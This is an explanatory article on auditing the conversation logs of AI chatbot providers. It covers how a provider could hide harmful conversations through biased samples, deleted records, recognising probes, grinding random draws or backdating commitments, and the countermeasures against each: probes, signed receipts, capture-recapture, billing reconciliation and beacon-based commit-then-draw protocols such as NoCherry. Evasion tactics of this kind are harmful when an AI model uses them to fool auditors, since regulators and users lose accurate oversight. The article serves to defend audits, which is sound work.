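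*Known totals* are counts for all the traffic, such as the number of conversations per day or in each language. They are much more useful if someone other than the provider did the counting, such as a cloud company that hosts the model or a large customer that meters its own use. But a total only helps the auditor check what it counts. In the worked example, the totals for language, length and hour all matched.

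Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) found in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* that a company can cheat even when the auditor has very detailed totals. Their auditor had the model's output for every record in the company's dataset and tested whether the supplied subset matched the full dataset. The company still found subsets that passed the test and reduced the apparent influence of an attribute such as gender by up to 90%. The paper measured influence with SHAP, a method for dividing responsibility for a model's output among its inputs.

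The auditor therefore wants totals that are closely related to the harm. Suppose a consumer regulator has received complaints about 50,000 of the March conversations, with enough text to identify each one. A fair sample of one conversation in a thousand should include about 50 of them. If all the complaints concern harmful answers, the doctored sample will include only about 25, a shortfall that is very unlikely to happen by chance.

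Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors keep the right to request additional samples. *Repeated overlapping samples* would add a consistency check. For example, an auditor who uses hash-threshold selection could request the records in the lowest 0.1% of the hash range and, after receiving them, request the range from 0.05% to 0.15%. About half of the first sample should appear again in the second.

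If the provider drops half of the harmful conversations from each delivery without checking what it sent before, about 25 harmful conversations that the auditor already holds will be missing from the second delivery. The auditor must keep a full copy of the first sample and choose the second range only after receiving it. I think this is the weakest of these checks, because a careful provider would decide once which conversations to hide and leave them out every time, so the samples would agree perfectly.

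The firing rates of the provider's own classifiers, meaning the share of conversations each one flags, can reveal a biased sample. Suppose a safety classifier that runs on all live traffic flags 60% of harmful conversations and 0.5% of harmless ones. If 2% of the month's conversations are harmful, it flags 1.69% of the total. The auditor runs the same classifier on a sample of 10,000 conversations and expects about 169 flags, but gets about 110. A test at the 5% level would catch a gap that large more than 99% of the time.

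A provider that expects this comparison can evade it by removing the harmful conversations that the classifier missed, which doesn't change the number of flags, and replacing the ones it caught with harmless conversations that it flagged by mistake. To make this harder, the auditor should have a copy of the classifier to run on the sample, and flag rates that the provider reported to a third party before it knew about the audit. Independent figures for how often the classifier's flags are correct would also help, because a smaller share of the flags would be correct in a sample padded with false alarms.

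### How far the argument goes

All of these attacks depend on the provider knowing which records to avoid. In the worked example, the provider's classifier must find at least half of the harmful conversations to bring the rate down from 2% to 1%. If it finds only 30%, the provider can't get much below 1.4%. Large providers already grade their traffic automatically, so they could probably find enough of the conversations involving familiar harms, such as violent or sexual content, but they would struggle to find a failure that nobody has recognised yet.

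The auditor in the 2019 experiments also lacked the most useful evidence, which was the lender's decisions about the 200 independent applicants whose incomes the auditor had. With those decisions, simply comparing approval rates would have revealed the unfairness more than 80% of the time, without examining the lender's sample. For an auditor of AI traffic, the difficulty is getting any independent conversations.

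These studies also don't show that providers cheat in this way, since the dishonest companies in their experiments are simulated. The closest real case they mention is a 2025 Reuters report, cited by Godinot and colleagues, that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which made its platform look cleaner than it was. Godinot and colleagues also mention that errors in data platforms shared with researchers undermined published work, so an auditor who finds a discrepancy should consider the possibility of error before alleging fraud.

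An auditor can make cheating harder by waiting until the sample arrives to decide what to measure. A provider that knows the auditor will measure harmful medical advice only has to replace conversations of that kind. If the auditor might measure any of fifty failures, the provider has to find and replace examples of all fifty, and each set of replacements gives the auditor another chance to notice something odd.

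## How can an auditor find conversations that were left out of the log?

The tests in the last section look for bias in the records an auditor has received. Even if the auditor picks record numbers at random and the provider hands over every record picked, the provider can hide failures by removing them from the sampling frame before the draw.

The chatbot from the last section served 10 million conversations in March and gave harmful answers in 200,000 of them. If the provider deletes half of those 200,000 and presents the remaining 9.9 million as its complete log, the harm rate in that log is 1.01%. A fair sample of 10,000 would give an estimate of about 1%, and an auditor who read all 9.9 million would get 1.01%. An honest provider with a true rate of 1.01% could have produced the same log, so the auditor can't tell the two providers apart by any calculation from the log.

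This is the problem behind the PCAOB's advice, described earlier, to look for unrecorded sales in shipping documents.

To check whether the log is complete, an auditor has to start with evidence from outside it, either a conversation they know took place or a total that someone counted separately.

### Probes

A *probe* is a conversation the auditor creates in order to look for it later. The auditor opens accounts like any other customer, holds some conversations, and keeps a copy of each with its time and identifier. Once the provider has fixed the frame, the auditor looks for the probes in it. (Looking in the sample would be useless, since a sample of one record in a thousand would leave out nearly all the probes even if the provider were honest.)

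The formula for random draws applies here too. If the provider has lost the records of 1% of its traffic, and the loss doesn't depend on content, 299 probes give a 95% chance that at least one probe is missing from the log. This check works well for detecting accidental losses, such as those from a server whose logs never reached the main database.

The provider in the example also removed 1% of its traffic, but 299 probes about recipes and spreadsheets would not expose it. The provider deleted only harmful conversations, so all 299 would still be in the frame. The auditor needs probes in which the system does something harmful. Each of those has a 50% chance of being deleted, so five give the auditor a 97% chance of finding at least one missing.

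At a harm rate of 2%, the auditor would need about 250 ordinary conversations to get five harmful ones, and fewer with prompts known to produce harmful answers. Such prompts are suitable here because a probe only has to resemble the records the provider would want to delete, although they are a poor way to estimate a harm rate. The auditor should spread these probes over many accounts, because a provider may ban an account that keeps provoking harmful answers. If the provider's published rules exclude banned accounts, it then has an excuse for the missing records.

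Researchers have run a similar check on social media platforms, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires to give vetted researchers access to public data. Most platforms do this through research APIs, which let a researcher's software request posts. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) recorded every post that TikTok and Instagram recommended to a set of test accounts around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, more than 4,000 in all. The researchers could retrieve only about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts through the research APIs.

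A published rule explains nearly all of the Instagram gap. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49.35% of the recommended posts came from smaller accounts. Only 2.47% came from accounts below the 100-follower threshold that Meta adopted in November 2025. On TikTok, 23% of posts were deleted or otherwise unavailable by March 4, 2025, four months after the collection ended.

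Bekavac and Mayer point out that moderators remove posts for breaking the rules, so the remaining data lack much of what a researcher studying harm would want. They could not tell how much each cause contributed to the missing data, because neither platform explains why a post is unavailable.

If an auditor's own test conversation is missing from the log, this is easier to interpret than a missing conversation that someone else posted, because only the auditor and the provider can delete it. If the auditor didn't delete it and no published rule excludes the account, the provider has lost or removed the record. The auditor can't tell which from one missing conversation, but if 20 harmful test conversations are missing and all 300 harmless ones are present, an accident is implausible.

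### How a provider can recognise a probe

A provider that can recognise probes will keep the records of those and delete others. Meta's handling of its ad library, mentioned in the last section, shows how much a company can learn by watching the people who check on it. According to internal documents that Reuters obtained and Carrier Management (2025) described, Meta wanted to make scam advertisements "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". After its staff cleaned up the results of popular searches, a memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in the final week and none in the last four days of that week.

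Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said it was disingenuous to call this misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He has a point, since users presumably saw fewer of those scams. But a regulator who relied on the same searches would have underestimated how common scams were among the ads that nobody had searched for.

Let q be the chance that the provider fails to recognise a probe, as in the formula from Godinot and colleagues in the last section, and let r be the share of harmful records it deletes. The chance of catching it with k harmful probes is then

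1 − (1 − qr)^k.

If a provider leaves half of its conversations out of the log (r = 0.5) and recognises none of the auditor's probes, five probes have a 97% chance of catching the omissions. If it recognises nine in ten probes, that chance falls to 23%, and the auditor needs 59 probes to raise it to 95%.

A provider could recognise an auditor's test conversation if the account is new or paid for by an audit firm, if the conversation comes from a data centre, or if it is worded like an exam question. The auditor can make test conversations harder to recognise by recruiting people who have used the service for years and asking them to hold the conversations on their own phones, in their own words.

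The auditor can also reveal the probes to the provider when checking them. If the auditor sends 300 identifiers to look up, the provider learns which accounts to treat carefully next year. The simplest remedy is for the provider to give the auditor a list of fingerprints, one for each record in the frame, to search on their own computer. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, the list for 10 million conversations takes up 320 MB. It reveals the number of records but none of their text.

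### Looking up records without revealing which ones

A provider may refuse to release such a list, or the auditor may want to read the stored version of a probe to check whether anyone has altered it. In either case, the auditor can use *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading one entry in a database without showing the database's owner which entry it was. The auditor sends an encrypted list of 0s with a single 1 at the position of the entry they want. The provider's software multiplies the database by this list, which it cannot decrypt, and returns the result. When the auditor decrypts the result, only the wanted entry remains, because every other entry was multiplied by 0.

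Godinot and colleagues built their 2026 audit protocol, R²esPIR, on this method. They designed it to check the answers of a classifier, such as a system that approves or rejects loans, and did not test it on logs. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider runs its classifier on all of them, stores the answers in a table, and gives the auditor a short digest that fixes the table's contents. The auditor then picks a random subset, adds a few cases whose correct answers they already know, and retrieves the answers privately. A cryptographic proof lets the auditor confirm that the answers came from the fixed table.

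The 2026 paper calculates what would happen in three real datasets if a provider tried to hide half the gap between two groups. In these calculations, the auditor reads half the candidate cases and knows 50 correct answers in advance.

| Dataset and groups compared | Answers to falsify, ordinary audit | Answers to falsify, hidden audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden audit |
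|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk scores, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS risk scores, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The protocol roughly doubles the chance of detection when that chance is low, but this doesn't help much in the hate speech data. The gap there was under one percentage point, and the smaller group made up only 8% of cases, so the provider had to falsify very few answers. The percentages come from the detection formula with q = 0.8, which Godinot and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

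Private retrieval itself takes little time and bandwidth. One lookup in a 1 GiB database took about 0.12 seconds and transferred 855 KiB of data, and one in an 8 GiB database took 3.6 seconds. These figures exclude setup, which includes the provider running its classifier on every candidate.

An auditor of chat logs could use the same lookup method. The provider would file each record at a position the auditor can work out from the conversation's identifier, and commit to the table with a digest before the auditor requests any records. The provider would not learn which records the auditor had checked, so the auditor could reuse the same accounts.

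But the method hides a probe only when the auditor checks it. In a loan audit, the provider sees a probe as one of thousands of cases that both sides agreed on. In a chat audit, the provider's servers handle the probe as a live conversation months before the check, and software can decide then whether it looks genuine, so the auditor still has to make the probe look like a real user's conversation.

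### Can clever probes beat random ones?

An auditor might hope to learn more from a limited number of probes by choosing them well. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies the equivalent question for queries to a classifier. It uses a framework introduced by Yan and Zhang in 2022, in which the company tells the auditor what type of model it uses and answers every query truthfully. After the audit, the company may switch to another model of the same type, as long as the new model repeats the answers already given, since the auditor could detect a changed answer by asking again. An audit is *manipulation-proof* if no permitted switch can change the measured property by more than a small tolerance.

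When the type of model is simple, each answer limits what the others can be, so carefully chosen queries can tell the auditor more than random ones. The 2024 paper proves that this advantage disappears when the model can fit any pattern of answers. Suppose there are 1,000 possible applicants, 500 in each of two groups, and the auditor queries 100. The company can give the other 900 any answers it likes. The difference between the groups' approval rates, which can run from −1 to 1, can still fall anywhere in a range 1.8 wide, whichever 100 applicants the auditor chose.

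A provider can decide record by record what to keep, so finding one conversation in the sampling frame doesn't show that any other is there, however similar. If the provider can still edit the frame after learning which records the auditor will look for (the probes), it can restore those and leave out the rest. When the provider has to fix the frame therefore matters more than which probes the auditor chooses. If the provider has to fix it before learning the probes, the auditor can use ordinary statistics to put an upper limit on the share of conversations of the kind the probes represent that are missing.

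### Receipts for every user

Users have millions of conversations with the AI, far more than the few hundred or few thousand an auditor can have. If the provider gave every user a *receipt*, a signed statement that it had registered the conversation, the auditor could use any of those conversations as a probe.

Web browsers already rely on a system of this kind, called Certificate Transparency. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, which are files that websites use to prove their identity. In 2011, hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued themselves false certificates for Google and other sites. Google's engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates. When an authority submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed receipt that commits the operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. Chrome and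 Safari reject new public certificates that come without such receipts. Website owners can search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in their name.

The logs are *append-only*: the operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. The operator's software computes a fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs to make new ones, and repeats this until one remains, which the operator signs and publishes. Changing any entry would change this final fingerprint. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies only the other fingerprints needed to compute the final one from that entry, 24 of them for a log of 10 million entries and 30 for a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries.

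At the end of each conversation, a chat provider's server could compute a fingerprint of the record, mixed with a random value so that nobody can guess the text from it, and send the user's app a signed receipt. A day later, the app would ask for proof that the fingerprint is in the public log. The auditor would then require the list of conversations it samples from to match the log entry for entry.

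Very few users need to check. If the provider omits 100,000 harmful conversations and one app in 10,000 checks at random, about ten checks will find a missing record, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 10,000. If the provider omits only 1,000, the chance of finding any falls to about 10%, so the app should check automatically every time to catch rare failures. A user whose receipt has no matching log entry also has the provider's signature, which is better evidence than an auditor's word that a probe took place.

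The weak point of receipts is that a provider can fail to issue them. Browsers reject certificates that lack a receipt, but chatbot users don't reject answers that lack one, and the app that could check for receipts usually comes from the provider. A provider could run a classifier on each answer and silently withhold receipts for the bad ones. Cheating would be harder if the server had to sign a receipt for the user's question before the model began to answer. Business customers who connect their own software to the API could check this themselves.

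The provider could show users one version of the log and the auditor another. Certificate Transparency has the same problem, and the remedy is for independent observers to compare the signed fingerprints of the log that they receive. When a user erases a conversation, the provider can delete the text but keep the conversation's fingerprint in the log. It should have to show the user's signed request, because otherwise it could claim that users had erased any conversation whose text is missing.

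Receipts don't stop a provider from adding invented conversations to the log. A provider with 10 million real conversations could halve its apparent harm rate by adding 10 million invented harmless ones, without omitting anything.

### Donated conversations

Without receipts, the auditor can ask users for copies of their conversations and look for those in the frame. A donated copy is weaker evidence than a receipt because it isn't signed, so the provider can claim the user edited or invented it. A conversation may also be missing because the donor deleted the original and forgot. But donated conversations have an advantage over probes if the auditor recruits donors only after the provider has fixed the frame, because the provider can't have known which conversations to keep.

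AI Forensics, a European non-profit, ran a check like this on TikTok. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (*TikTok's Research API*, 2025) took about 260,000 videos from viewing histories users had donated and requested information on each from the research API. The API returned nothing for 70,239 of them, or 27%.

Much of that gap had ordinary causes. About 36% of the 70,239 videos were deleted, private or visible only to friends. Another 18% were available through the API after all. The team had requested videos in batches of 100 to stay within TikTok's limit of 1,000 requests a day, and one unavailable video could stop the API from returning others in its batch. The remaining 46%, about one in eight of all the donated videos, were public on TikTok but unavailable to researchers through the API.

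Some of the missing videos came from Canada, which TikTok excludes according to its documentation, and a similar number were advertisements. The team could not explain the remaining 21% of the missing videos, or just under 6% of all donated videos. Some of these may have involved minors, whom TikTok also excludes, but a spot check suggested that this was not the only reason. The missing videos also included some of TikTok's own announcements, including one by its chief executive with more than 30 million views.

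An auditor who had stopped at the first result would have accused TikTok of withholding more than a quarter of the videos. Before drawing conclusions about missing chat records, an auditor should test the lookup on conversations known to be in the frame and require error messages that distinguish deleted records from excluded ones.

### Estimating how many are missing

A matching test can also give an estimate of the total number of missing records. Biologists use the method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second batch later, and see how many of those carry marks. If the first catch is n₁, the second is n₂, and m fish are in both, the estimated population is

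N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

For the March log, the first "catch" is the provider's frame. From a fair sample, the auditor estimates that the frame contains 100,000 harmful conversations. The second catch is 400 harmful conversations that users reported to a consumer regulator. The auditor finds 200 of these in the frame, so the estimated total is 100,000 × 400 / 200 = 200,000 harmful conversations, with half missing from the frame. Even if the 100,000 is exact, with 400 reports the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 182,000 to 222,000.

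The formula assumes that the two catches are independent, meaning that a reported conversation is as likely to be in the frame as any other harmful one. That may well be false. Suppose the true total is 200,000 and the provider's support staff save a copy of every conversation a user complains about. The auditor might find 360 of the 400 reported conversations and would estimate the total at only 111,000. If the provider instead deletes the reported conversations first and the auditor finds only 100, the estimate rises to 400,000.

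Matching errors also bias the result. If heavy redaction makes the auditor miss a tenth of the true matches, m falls from 200 to 180 and the estimate rises to 222,000. The auditor could leave out the provider's frame and compare two outside lists, but the lists would need to be long. Among 200,000 harmful conversations, a list of 400 and an independent list of 1,000 would share about two, too few for a useful estimate.

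### Checking the totals

*Reconciliation* means comparing the frame with totals from another system, which an auditor can do without knowing about any particular conversation. The most useful totals come from billing, because providers charge API customers by the token. If the 10 million conversations averaged 2,000 tokens, the billing records should total 20 billion tokens for March. A frame without the 100,000 deleted conversations would be 200 million tokens short, or 1%. The provider keeps both sets of figures, but it can't easily falsify the bills, since customers pay them and financial auditors check the revenue.

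The log and the billing records will never agree exactly. An engineer may count a retried request once while the billing software counts it twice, or the two systems may close the month in different time zones. If they normally agree to within 0.1%, a 1% gap stands out. But to hide a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the provider needs to delete only 1,000 conversations out of 10 million. The missing 2 million tokens would be 0.01% of the total, well within the usual discrepancy. Free users receive no bills, so for them the auditor has to rely on the provider's own measurements of server load unless it can physically tap the provider's network.

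*Sequence numbers* are more precise. If the provider's servers number every conversation in the order it starts, a deleted one leaves a gap. A dishonest provider can renumber the records before handing over the frame, but not if users saw the numbers at the time. Suppose the auditor's first probe in March received number 40,000,000 and the last received 50,000,000. About 10 million conversations started in between, so a frame that lists 9.9 million for that period is missing about 100,000. Services with many servers often assign random identifiers instead, because a shared counter slows them down. Random identifiers don't show gaps, so the provider would have to keep a separate counter on each server, and the auditor would have to allow for gaps caused by crashes.

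A provider can defeat any comparison of totals by replacing each deleted conversation with an invented one of the same length and number. The auditor needs probes or receipts to catch this. Totals can help reveal invented conversations added to the log as padding, which receipts miss, because 10 million of them would add 20 billion tokens that nobody had paid for.

### How an outsider found half of Facebook's US users missing

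In 2021, a researcher found an omission in a Facebook dataset by comparing it with other figures. Facebook had given academics data on how people viewed, clicked and shared links, through a research partnership called Social Science One. The academics had used the data to study misinformation for about two years, and believed it covered all US users because Facebook had told them so. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), it covered only about half of US users, and these were the ones who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear.

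Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts, according to *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021). Engadget identified these figures as the Widely Viewed Content Report, which Facebook had first released that August. Facebook had not made the two sets of figures agree. It had published the report for another purpose, to show that the most-viewed content is not necessarily what gets the most likes and comments (Facebook, *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report*, 2021).

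Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised. Some researchers said they had lost months of work, and one reportedly wondered whether the company was undermining them on purpose. The corrected data make that unlikely, because the omission had made Facebook look worse than it was. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, calculated that fake news made up 10% of clicks in the faulty dataset for December 2018 and 7% in the corrected one.

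An exclusion that Facebook had disclosed distorted the estimate more than the hidden error did. The dataset left out links with fewer than 100 public shares, and people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links they see. In a representative panel run by the measurement company Nielsen, fake news accounted for only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook. The disclosed exclusion therefore explains the rise from 2.5% to 7%, and the hidden error explains the rise from 7% to 10%.

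Allen and colleagues came close to finding the error. In July 2021, seven weeks before Facebook announced it, they published a comparison that applied the 100-share rule to the Nielsen panel. They got 7%, while Facebook's dataset gave 10%. They had considered innocent explanations for the difference, such as the balance between phones and desktop computers. They had no strong reason to suspect that half the users were missing, because they had no figure for how many the dataset should have contained.

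## How can the choice of sample be taken out of the provider's hands?

Even if the provider's list of conversations is complete, somebody has to choose which ones the auditor reads. The provider has a reason to steer that choice, and outsiders may not trust the auditor with it either. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the problem with a factory inspection. A manufacturer who can predict which items the inspector will test can make those properly and fake the rest. An inspector who secretly controls the choice could work with someone inside the factory to find too many faults or too few.

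*Commit-then-draw* takes the choice away from both the provider and the auditor. The provider first commits to its records in a way that makes any later change detectable. A random number generated afterwards then determines the sample. The order matters because a provider that knew the number first could put harmless conversations in the positions that would be sampled.

### Dice and ballot lists

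Election officials in several US states already work in this order when they carry out *risk-limiting audits*. They examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the result (Lindeman and Stark, *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, 2012). To draw ballots at random, they need a *ballot manifest*, which IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021) defines as a log of where and how the ballots are stored. If the manifest records 400 ballots in each box, for example, ballot number 4,731 is the 331st in box 12.

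Colorado's secretary of state picks the contests to audit by the Friday after Election Day, but nobody knows the random number until a public meeting on the thirteenth day, according to Verified Voting, a non-profit that tracks US election rules. *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (Colorado Department of State, 2025) describes how officials at that meeting rolled 20 ten-sided dice, one for each digit of the number. In Georgia, twenty people each rolled one die in May 2026, according to *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026).

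A short program then turns the 20 digits, called the *seed*, into a list of ballots. Orange County, California, publishes its seed and names the program, so observers can use both with the manifest to reproduce the sample (Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* links to a tool for doing so).

The internet's main standards body, the IETF, uses a similar method to pick ten people from about 100 volunteers for its nominations committee. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004; RFC 3797) sets out the rules. The organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers and the exact program, and say which future lottery draws will supply the random numbers. In Eastlake's example with 25 volunteers, the program hashes the lottery results into one huge number, divides it by 25 and adds one to the remainder. The result is 17, so the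 seventeenth volunteer is selected. For the next place, the program makes a second number and divides it by 24, and so on.

Two of Eastlake's practical rules apply directly to chat logs. First, organisers must not change the list after publishing it, even to remove someone ineligible, because one deletion changes the list's length and can change every selection. Instead, they leave the person in and skip them if the draw picks them. Second, organisers should avoid random sources that need interpretation. The IETF had trouble with stock prices because, after a trading suspension or a share split, someone had to decide which price to use when the other random inputs were already known.

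A stored conversation is much easier to alter after the dice roll than a paper ballot in a sealed box, because an engineer can rewrite it in seconds. A numbered list of conversations is therefore not enough. The provider also has to commit to the contents of every conversation before the roll, without showing them to anyone.

### Fixing the records without showing them

The provider can use the fingerprints described earlier, made with a hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. If the provider publishes a conversation's fingerprint today and the conversation itself next month, anyone can hash the text to check that it hasn't changed.

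As with receipts, the provider adds a random value so that nobody can guess a short conversation and confirm the guess by hashing it. This value, called a *salt*, is 32 bytes long, and the provider chooses a separate one for each record and keeps it secret. Leaving out a fixed label, the fingerprint becomes

c = SHA-256(salt ‖ SHA-256(record))

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The provider puts all the fingerprints in a numbered list, adds the rules for the draw, and signs the result. Hashing this signed list gives a single 32-byte commitment to everything in it. To reveal a record later, the provider hands over the text and its salt, and the auditor checks that they produce the listed fingerprint.

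Karamuk and colleagues credit the law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and others, 2017) with combining commitments and fair random choices to oversee automated decisions. Kroll and his co-authors also recognised the problem Karamuk and colleagues warn about, that a decision-maker could draw random values repeatedly and keep the set it liked best.

### A random number that nobody controls

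Dice work well at a public meeting but are awkward for an audit with participants in four countries. Such an audit can instead use a *randomness beacon*, a public service that publishes new random values on a fixed schedule. NIST started its beacon project after the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that public randomness could help people audit voting machines. The project's page, *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, lists two aims that match the factory example: to stop auditors from biasing a selection, or being accused of it, and to stop the people under audit from learning the selection in advance.

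The NIST beacon publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. It signs each value and includes a hash of the previous one, so NIST can't change an old value without being noticed. But users still have to trust NIST not to learn a value early and pass it to someone. Kelsey and colleagues call insider threats a main challenge and describe a way to combine several beacons. With each value, a beacon also publishes the hash of another random number, then reveals the number itself a minute later. Every beacon has therefore fixed its number before seeing the others', and the combined result is unpredictable as long as at least one beacon is honest.

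The League of Entropy, a group of organisations in different places, jointly runs a single randomness beacon. Verdict, a technology news site, explained that no one member can control the output. The beacon also keeps working if some members go offline. Each member holds a share of a signing key. When enough members have signed the number of the current round, their partial signatures are combined into one signature, and the hash of that signature is the random value. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the members can't try several and pick one. If enough members colluded, though, they could compute future values early.

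Not every public source of random numbers is suitable. Karamuk and colleagues rule out the one built into the Ethereum cryptocurrency network because the last participants to contribute can bias the outcome. Eastlake warned of the same weakness in 2004. Someone with a little influence over the final source can work out what each possible result would lead to and push for the one they prefer. The final source should therefore supply much of the randomness and be very hard to influence.

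Kelsey and colleagues recommend writing down every decision before the random value appears: which beacon, which minute, which list, how many selections, which program, and what happens if the beacon fails. The user hashes this written statement with the beacon's value to produce the seed. Anyone who hasn't published a statement in advance should use the value from noon, preferably on the first of the month. Otherwise, people may suspect them of trying different times of day until one gave a convenient answer.

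### A protocol that combines these parts

Karamuk and colleagues designed the NoCherry protocol mainly for auditing private collections of AI test questions. Nobody has tried it on chat logs, but a provider could use it for a month's traffic in much the same way.

The provider prepares its list of salted fingerprints and signs it together with the beacon's current round number, called the *anchor round*. It sends the signed commitment to several servers, each run by a different organisation. Each server records the arrival time and checks that the beacon is not due to publish the random value from two rounds after the anchor for at least another second. It then waits for that value, uses it to select the records, and returns a signed receipt stating what arrived, when, and which records were selected. The servers see only fingerprints until the provider reveals the selected records.

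The anchor keeps network delays from making servers select different samples. NoCherry uses the League of Entropy's beacon, which produces a value every three seconds. If each server used the next value after the commitment arrived, a small delay could lead two servers to use different values. When Karamuk and colleagues tested that approach with three servers and arrivals spread over 1.5 seconds, the servers disagreed in half of the trials. With the anchor rule, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct round. A server must reject a commitment that arrives too late, so the provider has between two and five seconds after signing to get it to every server.

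NoCherry can turn the random value into a sample in two ways. In *batch mode*, it shuffles the list using a seed made from the random value and the commitment, and takes exactly the agreed number of records. In *per-item mode*, it uses the hash-threshold selection described earlier, with a seed that arrives only after the provider has fixed the records.

If k of the n records are bad, batch mode selects at least one of them with probability

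1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where m is the sample size and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m records from n. In per-item mode with selection rate p, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The two usually agree closely. With 1,000 records, ten of them bad, and a 10% sample, both give about 0.65. They differ for tiny samples. If half of 100 records are bad and p is 1%, batch mode draws one record and catches a bad one half the time, while per-item mode manages 39.5%, because it often selects nothing at all.

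The auditor, or anyone else with the receipts and the revealed records, can repeat every step afterwards. They check the signatures, the beacon value and the registration time, run the selection again, and hash each revealed record. They don't need to contact the servers, so they could check the sample years later, even if the servers had shut down.

These checks assume that standard cryptography is secure, that the dishonest beacon members are too few to compute values early, and that at least one of the required servers reports the time correctly. They also assume that the selection program's output is indistinguishable from random, which matters because there are far more possible samples than seeds. Choosing 10,000 records from 10 billion so that every possible sample is equally likely would take about 214,000 random bits, and NoCherry's seed has 256. The program stretches the seed into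 as many numbers as it needs, as cryptographic software routinely does.

NoCherry needs little computing time. On an Apple M3 Max laptop, committing to 100,000 records took 0.2 seconds, and signing took another 0.085 seconds. Checking a receipt took 0.12 seconds in batch mode and 0.24 seconds in per-item mode, and checking 10,000 revealed records took less than half a second. The list needs about 67 bytes per record. The researchers measured all this on their own machines, without the delays of a real network between organisations, and the current version isn't in production use. They plan to use it first for a video benchmark whose test cases belong to several institutions.

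A private audit could do without the servers and the beacon if everyone who will read the report trusts the auditor. The provider can email the auditor the 32-byte commitment, and the auditor can then roll dice to choose the records. TRUCE, an earlier system for private AI tests that Karamuk and colleagues discuss, lets the auditor choose the records in roughly this way. The servers and the beacon mainly help convince readers who think the auditor might be careless or on the provider's side.

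### Drawing again until the sample looks good

A provider can try to get around the random draw through what cryptographers call *grinding*. It registers several versions of the same list, which differ only in their order or salts, and each version gets an independent sample. The provider then publishes the receipt for the version whose sample is most favorable to it.

If a single draw catches a bad record with probability P, a provider that secretly makes g draws gets at least one clean sample with probability 1 − P^g. In the earlier example of ten bad records in 1,000, making five draws instead of one raises that chance from 35% to 88%. Fifty bad records are much harder to hide, since even five draws give the provider only a 2.2% chance of a clean sample.

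For chat logs, this means grinding is most dangerous when the failure is rare. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a fair sample of 10,000 contains about 200 harmful ones, and the best of 1,000 hidden draws would still contain about 155, which lowers the apparent rate only to about 1.55%. But if the failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a fair sample of the same size has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and the best of five draws has a 90% chance of containing none.

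NoCherry prevents repeat draws by tying each commitment to a name that the auditor fixes before the audit. The name consists of the provider's signing key, a label such as "March traffic" and a sequence number. The auditor also lists in advance the servers that must each supply a receipt. An honest server refuses to register a second commitment under the same name, so one honest server on the list is enough to prevent a second valid draw. The defence fails if the auditor accepts any name or key the provider offers, because the provider can generate new keys at will. This should be easy to avoid with AI providers, because the auditor knows which company it is auditing.

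### Walking away from a bad draw

The beacon's value is public, so before the auditor receives anything, the provider can see which records it will have to reveal. If the sample looks bad, the provider could claim that one of the servers never answered, abandon the attempt and start again under a new name. The excuse would be believable because servers do sometimes fail to answer in time. Karamuk and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the anchor, and even with the more reliable one, 14 of 140 trials failed to get a receipt from all three servers. Those failures occurred only when the researchers spread the arrivals over 2.5 seconds or more.

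The auditor should therefore query the servers directly for what they registered under the agreed name. Any commitment they hold that is signed by the provider counts as the audit, and the audit fails if the provider can't produce the complete set of receipts and records for it. The auditor allows a new name only if every server responds and none has a commitment under the old name.

This is strict, because a real network fault at one server can make an honest provider fail. The simplest way to reduce that risk is to use a later beacon value. An auditor reviewing a month of traffic doesn't need to finish within seconds, so they could give the provider an hour to reach the servers, as long as everyone agrees on the beacon round beforehand.

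### Backdating a commitment

A provider colluding with the server could wait for the random value, prepare a suitable list, and have the server record an earlier arrival time. The anchor round doesn't prevent this, because the beacon's schedule is public and anyone can write down an old round number.

Backdating is worse than hidden redrawing, because the provider can try as many lists as its computers can handle. For example, if a sample would contain ten examples of a rare failure on average, it has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none. A provider that already knows the random value can keep changing one salt and rerunning the selection until it gets such a sample, which takes about 22,000 attempts on average.

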